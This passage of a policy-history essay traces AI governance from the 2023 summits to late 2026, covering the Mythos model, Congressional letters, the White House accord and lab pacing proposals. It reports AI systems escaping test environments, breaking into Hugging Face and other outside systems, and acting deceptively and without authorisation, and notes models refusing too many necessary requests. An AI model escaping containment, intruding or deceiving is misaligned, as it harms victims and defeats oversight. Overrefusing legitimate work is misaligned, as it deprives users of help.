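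The Trump administration's own reason was competition with China, and CyberScoop (2025) reported from Paris that it ranked this competition and innovation above safety. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose success led to record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and one prominent Trump donor compared it to Sputnik. R1 could have influenced Vance's speech, but it came far too late to explain the French decisions. Rivalry with China was also strong under Biden. His administration tightened controls on chip exports to China, but it also held talks with Chinese officials about AI and signed the Bletchley text alongside China. So rivalry alone doesn't lead a government to drop the subject of risk, though a sudden fear of losing may.

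The interests of host countries fit the early dates much better. Mistral, a French AI company, raised €105 million in June 2023, a few months before France turned against the rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister under President Macron, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records that France then gave its summit five workstreams, one of which covered trust, safety and security. India emphasised development and practical uses, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). TIME described the Paris and New Delhi summits as partly trade fairs for their hosts.

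Each of the four summits had a different lead host, so we can't separate the effect of the host from the effect of the date. The G7 allows a partial check. France hosted both the Paris summit, where severe risk disappeared from the text, and the G7 summit at Evian, where some concern about risk returned, so something other than the host must have changed in between. But two summits of different kinds are weak evidence, and Macron also had a national interest at Evian in gaining wider access to the leading American models.

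Economic hopes are harder to date, because they grew steadily. The Paris summit ended with investments in the hundreds of billions, and the New Delhi summit closed with what *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) called a "$200 billion boost". Similar priorities appeared in domestic policy. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force wrote in *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) that only four of its thirty members focused on safety, and that everyone else was there to talk about growth. Such hopes can explain a gradual drift in the texts, and they are probably why the hosts' interests were so strong. They don't explain the partial recovery at Evian, four months after New Delhi, because nothing suggests that governments had stopped hoping to profit from AI.

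The remaining explanation is disappointment, or relief, that the predicted harms had not arrived. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay from an AI investment firm, made this case shortly before Trump returned to office, arguing that AI-assisted biological attacks remained hypothetical, AI agents were too unreliable for sophisticated misuse, and faked videos hadn't wrecked any major election. The firm has an interest in this conclusion, but what happened to one pledge is consistent with it. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies promised to limit the risks that AI posed to that year's elections. The promise expired at the end of the year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

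Disappointment does not easily explain how the retreat began, though, because the first steps came too early. France turned against the EU rules about a year after ChatGPT's release and had renamed its summit within six months of Bletchley, before most of the 2024 elections and long before anyone could say that the forecasts of 2023 had failed. Disappointment better explains why the retreat later met so little resistance. It also implies that concern should return when harms seem closer, and some evidence suggests it does. According to Bitter, the Evian meeting discussed AI companies' most capable models five days after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them over national security.

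The Air Street essay also offers a less noticed explanation. By the end of 2024, people worried about safety had obtained much of what they asked for, including government institutes that tested the leading companies' models before release. Attention can fall because a demand has been partly met, so the debate can become quieter even while work on the problem increases.

Judging by the dates alone, the most plausible sequence is that European commercial interests began to weaken the emphasis on safety in late 2023, and the change of government in Washington later turned this gradual decline into open opposition. Whittlestone listed possible causes without ordering them, but the order matters because a forecaster watching only elections would have expected the summits to stay focused on safety until at least mid-2024.

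### How much survived

The names of the summits and institutes make the retreat from safety look larger than it is. On 24 February 2025, ten days after Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. It said the renamed institute would be critical to dealing with such risks (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). So ministers had removed "safety" from the name but kept loss of control within the institute's work. The institute still gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

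The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, also continued. It is led by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement. An interim edition appeared for the Seoul summit and a full one for Paris, and its organisers planned to present the next at New Delhi, where the agreed text doesn't mention risk. Kraus lists other examples of continued attention to AI risk from 2025: cooperation between the Canadian and British institutes, a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and new AI laws in California, Texas and Utah. But Kraus considers such examples "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

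Both views can be right, because they concern different things. The institutes and the scientific report, both lasting effects of 2023, kept producing knowledge while political attention fell. Efforts that required governments to agree on new obligations suffered. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety policies, and ministers had intended to work on thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris and New Delhi texts did not advance either project. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

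Even the work that continued was presented differently. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Britain's minister for AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the effort would "build trust, enable adoption" and help AI bring prosperity to everyone.

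## Spring and summer 2026: the Mythos model and a run of incidents

Less than two months after governments left severe risk out of the New Delhi text, senior American officials were holding urgent meetings about a single AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could start repairs before anyone else had a similar model.

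Officials worried mainly about how little time they had to fix the flaws. Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no fix yet because the software's developers don't know about them. Finding them used to take rare skill, which limited the number of attackers. A model can find them in bulk, but people still have to check each report, write a patch and install it in every bank and hospital that runs the software. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The company expected a competitor to match Mythos within six to 18 months, so officials had a rough deadline, which is rare with AI.

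Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful, but tests by the British government gave the claim some independent support. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* rated Mythos a step up on earlier models, when cyber performance was already improving quickly. One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

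### The first five weeks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about Mythos at a meeting arranged on short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. The same-day response makes the government look faster than it was, because Anthropic had already been discussing the model with officials, and many of the bankers were in Washington for another event. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian banks on 10 April.

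The White House moved more slowly. In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy, met technology companies and their trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by 4 May the administration was considering safety tests for new models, and that many of the ideas resembled those in the revoked Biden order. The next day the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

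This was a striking change from Vance's speech in Paris fifteen months earlier. But Mythos probably wasn't the only cause. One of Axios' sources said officials were already working on part of the plan, a framework for testing models the government uses, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The letter of 13 May

Congress was slower still. On 13 May, 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to ask for a briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signers when it broke the news, but the final letter has 35.

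Most of the signers' seven requests concerned ordinary software flaws. They asked for a plan for handling a flood of vulnerability reports, help for hospitals and other critical services in installing patches, and early access to the best models for trusted defenders. They mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in three requests, each time after cyberattack. They mentioned automated AI research in one, which asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in what models can do. They worried that if a model could help develop its successor, its theft would be more serious and the government would have less time to respond. They wrote that "the lesson from Mythos is not limited to cybersecurity", but did not mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

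The 35 members of Congress could have raised loss of control, because the relevant evidence was already public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic's own documentation described earlier versions of Mythos acting recklessly, deceptively and without authorisation during tests. One of them escaped a restricted environment. The members cited two other Anthropic documents about Mythos, both on its hacking ability. A letter to a cyber official will naturally concentrate on cyberattack, so it doesn't show what the members privately feared. But it is good evidence that they thought cyberattack, not loss of control, was the danger worth raising with the White House.

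### A cancelled ceremony and a shutdown

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the reversal largely to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and describes the draft as about as mild as a serious response could be. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Yet days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory, so his coalition was divided.

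On 2 June, Trump signed a softer version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so Hassett's comparison with medicines no longer applies. It defines the models it covers by their hacking ability alone, which leaves out the biological weapons and automated research that the House members had ranked second. Like the members' letter, the order addresses patching and early access, but the letter can't have prompted it, because the press had described the plan nine days before they wrote.

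*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach, which was a fair reading of the order. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. Meanwhile, OpenAI had restricted access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

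Mythos therefore changed the government's conduct much more than its written rules. Counting only laws and orders would have shown a small response in June 2026, even though the government had just forced a company to withdraw its best products worldwide.

### July and August: models outside their tests

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, reported a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Models under test had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face without being told to. On 22 July Representative Greg Casar called the news "extremely alarming", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).

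By 23 July House members had proposed two bills. One, from a bipartisan group of six, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had both signed the May letter ten weeks earlier, which did not address loss of control. Both groups may well have had drafts ready, since two days is very little time to write legislation. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had already called for government testing of the most powerful models.

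OpenAI's announcement led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The intrusions had gone undetected for months, so the cluster of incidents in late July partly reflects when companies disclosed them rather than when they happened. The announcement dates alone suggest a sudden deterioration in the models' behaviour that may not have happened.

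In a letter on 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to immediately schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. The 19 signers, all Democrats, described the incidents as a possible early warning of "a much larger catastrophe", but the institutions they named as vulnerable were hospitals and banks, much as in May. They also devoted a paragraph to job losses.

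Twenty-nine Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives sent a companion letter to OpenAI that addressed control in much more detail. Its 23 questions covered how often models had acted outside their authorised limits, whether any had tried to undermine oversight of future models, and whether the company would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before better safeguards were in place.

Of the 19 people who wrote to the Speaker, only Ro Khanna had also signed the May letter, as had four of the 29 who wrote to OpenAI. In total, 62 House members signed at least one of the three letters. The small overlap doesn't show that the earlier signers disagreed with the August letters, because people sign what a colleague brings to them, and a Republican organised the May letter while Casar organised both August ones. But mostly different people raised the concern about control in August, after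 a different kind of event, so it did not simply grow out of the concern about cyberattack in May.

Some lawmakers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the summer. On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration about its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They mentioned the July incident and supported action on "misalignment in the models themselves", meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. But most of the letter was about how secret and unpredictable restrictions could harm American companies. They noted that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the leading American models refused too many necessary requests.

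### How quickly officials responded, and for how long

The table counts the days from each public announcement to some of the official responses.

| Announcement | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | 0 |
| | House letter to the National Cyber Director | 36 |
| | Executive order | 56 |
| OpenAI incident, 21 July | Two House bills proposed | 2 |
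| | Letter asking the Speaker for hearings | 20 |
| Anthropic incidents, 30 July | Same letter to the Speaker | 11 |

Members of Congress responded much faster in July than in April. One reason may be that an actual break-in is easier to grasp than a company's statement about what its model could do. Mythos may also have prepared them. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes a Congress that had paid little attention to AI between Schumer's closed briefings and Mythos, and Anthropic had briefed the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors by mid-May. Two cases are too few to show how much each reason mattered.

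The decline in attention is much harder to date. There is no known weekly count of coverage of Mythos or the July incidents, and new events kept occurring before interest in the last one had faded. One rough indicator is how long ambitious proposals survived. Hassett suggested drug-style approval on 6 May, and the president signed an order ruling out licensing on 2 June, so that idea lasted less than four weeks inside the White House.

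The July incident stayed on the agenda longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into it in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But OpenAI had recently published its own findings, and Anthropic researchers' new warnings were in the news that week, so the investigation doesn't show that interest had lasted through August on its own.

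### Similar events that drew little response

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison with Mythos. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, it completed the British institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos, and did better on a range of smaller tests. Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months had been far too long. Its arrival arguably made the situation more urgent, since defenders had lost most of their head start, but GPT-5.5 set off no comparable round of emergency meetings. The 35 House members didn't name it in their letter, although the institute had published the model's result two weeks earlier.

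GPT-5.5 did have some influence. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, writes that Bessent pressed the administration to take both models seriously. Still, Mythos drew a much stronger reaction, even though the two models had similar abilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, recruited famous partners and warned officials in advance, and people took these steps as a sign of how alarmed to be. GPT-5.5 also came second, when the ability was no longer new. Sceptics could then argue, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports, that a model about as capable as Mythos on many tests had launched without causing a cyber catastrophe.

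An actual attack in 2025 had drawn less attention than Mythos. That September, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's AI to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross about it in December. The case was one of several signs of growing concern in Congress, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it did not lead the White House to reconsider testing models before release. Mythos was unreleased and had harmed nobody, so harm alone cannot explain why it drew the stronger political response. DeepSeek's R1 had captured politicians' attention earlier in 2025, but mainly as evidence that China was catching up.

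In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it had classified as high risk for cybersecurity. The company left out certain safeguards against misalignment, arguing that the model could not act independently for long periods. House Democrats asked about that decision in a letter to OpenAI in August, six months after the release and three weeks after the company admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

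## September 2026: a researcher's resignation and the reaction in Congress

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In a post on X explaining his decision, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

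Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a vast amount of text. His claim was about what AI developers believe, and he gave no probability. He also reported no misconduct. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from talking up its value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

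### The first three days

Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That is at least twice the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and it covers a much shorter period. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported, though people outside the company can't easily check this.

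On Wednesday, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the post. Cruz had earlier attacked "so-called 'safety' standards". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

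By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, 19 members took 20 days to write to the Speaker asking for hearings. Part of the difference is that a member can post on X in minutes, while a letter has to circulate between offices.

Solender describes lawmakers as still being at the stage of "concepts of a plan", and the proposals varied a good deal in ambition:

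- Representative Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill that he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced in July.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu had also raised privately with House Democratic leaders.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Of the three proposals, only the kill switch already existed as a bill. Its co-sponsor, Moran, was calm, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. The ban would need the approval of both chambers and the president. A House select committee would need only a majority of the House, which makes it the easiest of the three to achieve, but it would not regulate anything by itself. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to pursue it, and some members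 privately objected that it would intrude on existing committees.

Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote for the following week on a narrower subject, the regulation of data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as an issue to take up in 2027 if they won a majority.

### Amodei's essay and Trump's reply

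On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought a more capable group of AI agents could have turned into a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

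He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this on its own, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

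Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause called for in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 the models had become worth studying, and that even a year or two more could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that governments might have used the extra time to prepare, even if researchers had learned little from it.

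Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but President Trump did not. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On Monday he dismissed the push for guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His main reason was rivalry with China, as it had been when he postponed his executive order in May. Trump talked about AI a great deal that month, so he is a clear case of high attention without the belief that usually goes with it.

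### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

People from AI companies had been giving similar warnings for more than three years, and Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with several of them. The view counts in the table are Lichtenberg's, except the one for Coxon's post, which comes from the separate Fortune article cited above. The last column adds the time left before the next federal election.

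| Warning | Views on X | After the Hugging Face break-in? | Time to next federal election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | no figure | No | 18 months |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | 6 months |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours | No | 9 months |
| More than 1,100 AI company employees sign an open letter, July 2026 | no figure | Yes | 3 months |
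| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | more than 150 million in two days | Yes | 8 weeks |

Insider status can't explain the reaction, because everyone in the table was an insider. Hinton and Leike were far better known in the field than Coxon.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is critical of the companies, thought the replies mattered more than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he points out that former employees had made such claims before, and says he was more shocked that people still working at Anthropic agreed. The July letter is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it after the break-in and it caused no comparable reaction. But the letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which is easy to read without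 alarm. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone and gave a number. Serving staff had probably never described the danger so bluntly to so large an audience, and the bluntness may have mattered more than the fact that they still worked there.

The summer's incidents made Coxon's warning easier to believe. He pointed to them, and local television reports on his resignation, such as WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), used the break-in as background. The July letter shows that the incidents were not enough on their own to produce the reaction in Congress, but they may have been necessary. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" had come from the same company seven months earlier, before the incidents, and drew little attention in Congress.

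The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to attack the party in control. Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years". This helps explain why most of the members who spoke up were Democrats. The election is a weaker explanation for the timing, because Leike resigned six months before a presidential election without prompting a similar reaction. It also doesn't explain why Luna and Cruz, both Republicans, spoke up.

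On 8 September, OpenAI also published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had solved it in 88 hours. Anyone who saw both stories that day had good reason to take talk of superintelligence more seriously. But the members of Congress whom Solender quotes talk about Coxon, regulation and each other, not mathematics, so we can only guess at the proof's effect on Congress.

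Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Polls had first shown a majority against data centres in February and March, just as Sharma resigned. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, the Republican Greg Abbott and the Democrat Josh Shapiro, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, a politician could criticise AI companies with little political risk. The vote Johnson scheduled fits this explanation, because data centres were the only AI issue on which Republican leaders were ready to act. It is less clear that anger about electricity bills makes people worry about extinction.

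Chance also played a large part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it, which spreads it further. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happen to share a post early. Cascades spread false claims just as well as true ones, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. X also counts repeat views, so fewer than 150 million people saw the post.

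Further news kept the story in the press, so the effect of the post is hard to isolate. Within the same week, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

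Most likely, the incidents and the mood about data centres had made Congress ready to react by late summer, and a blunt statement from serving staff then set off the reaction. An observer in August could have noticed that Congress was ready to react, but nobody could have known that this resignation would be the trigger or that it would come on 8 September.

### The doubters

Some doubters thought Coxon was mistaken, though the senior House Democrat who told Solender "I think he's wrong" still wanted Congress to get "a better handle" on AI. Others, mostly on the left, worried more about who would benefit from the alarm than about whether the danger was real.

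In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the mood "mass panic", which they considered the worst setting for making policy, and argued that the government could use existing laws. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. If rivals slow down together, each can spend less without losing ground, and Wimbish and Dayen described the companies' plans to coordinate as forming a cartel. They also considered OpenAI's finances when interpreting Altman's recent statement that the company would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety".

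The political communication scholar Dave Karpf was also suspicious, but started from nearly the opposite facts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing its own share sale. A company in that position gains if all the competitors keep their current places. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

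A financial motive for slowing down is hard to test because it fits both a company short of money and one ahead of its rivals. The evidence from September is mixed. Altman's delay deprived OpenAI of a source of cash, but the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere. A financial interest in slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, but it does give legislators a reason to write the rules themselves.

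### How the Senate bill stalled

Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill separate from the three proposals that members of Congress were discussing on X. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed over how far to go, though the bill remained the most likely route to a law that year.

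The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were doing so, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that the law would have overridden state AI laws. The draft was much stronger than Trump's June order, which had explicitly ruled out licensing.

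OpenAI was the talks' main supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups, among them the people most worried about AI, were sceptical and thought the bill might let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). The draft included a power to block models, but under its duty of care the company would make the first judgement about which steps are reasonable. The bill would also replace existing state laws with rules that a friendly commerce secretary might not enforce. In the House, Johnson preferred to speak of a "partnership" with the companies.

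By 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). She wanted a federal role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The release of a separate Democratic framework suggests that the parties were not close to agreeing on a joint text.

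### The White House accord

On the day the news about the Senate talks broke, Trump hosted the leading AI companies and announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems without being asked to. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

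Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and contains none of the limits on speed that Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed and called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the matter as largely settled. The alarm did lead Trump to respond, though in about the least demanding way available. He had blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and was now asking companies to let outsiders check their controls.

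During President Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the US and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei later praised. But in early October, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### What the midterms showed

In polling on the midterm elections of 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Few candidates had mentioned the subject four years earlier. In polls that compared issues, however, the economy ranked far ahead.

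These findings are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but rank only one first. If all 100 voters in a sample rank the economy first and 56 of them also call AI a major factor, AI scores 56% on one question and zero on the other. The ranking is more useful to politicians deciding how to spend a week of campaigning or a year of legislating.

The 56% also combines voters who are angry about electricity bills with voters who fear extinction, and the earlier polls on electricity rates suggest that there are many in the first group. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people voted with catastrophic risk in mind, and that share could be far lower. It does show that candidates had an audience for criticism of the AI industry.

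After the election, some members formed a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety in November. Its founders want it to produce meaningful legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The caucus had 26 members, fewer than the group that had called for urgent action in September, though joining a caucus takes more commitment than writing a post.

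### The laboratories' proposals in November

The companies returned to the subject on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced models. He repeated that he considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

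Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, and competitors aren't pausing. The small effect supports Amodei's argument that a slowdown needs coordination, and means the delay is mainly a signal.

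On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. By early December the two companies agreed that some limit was desirable but disagreed about how to measure it, and they were still far from a limit that either could enforce on the other.

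### What had become law

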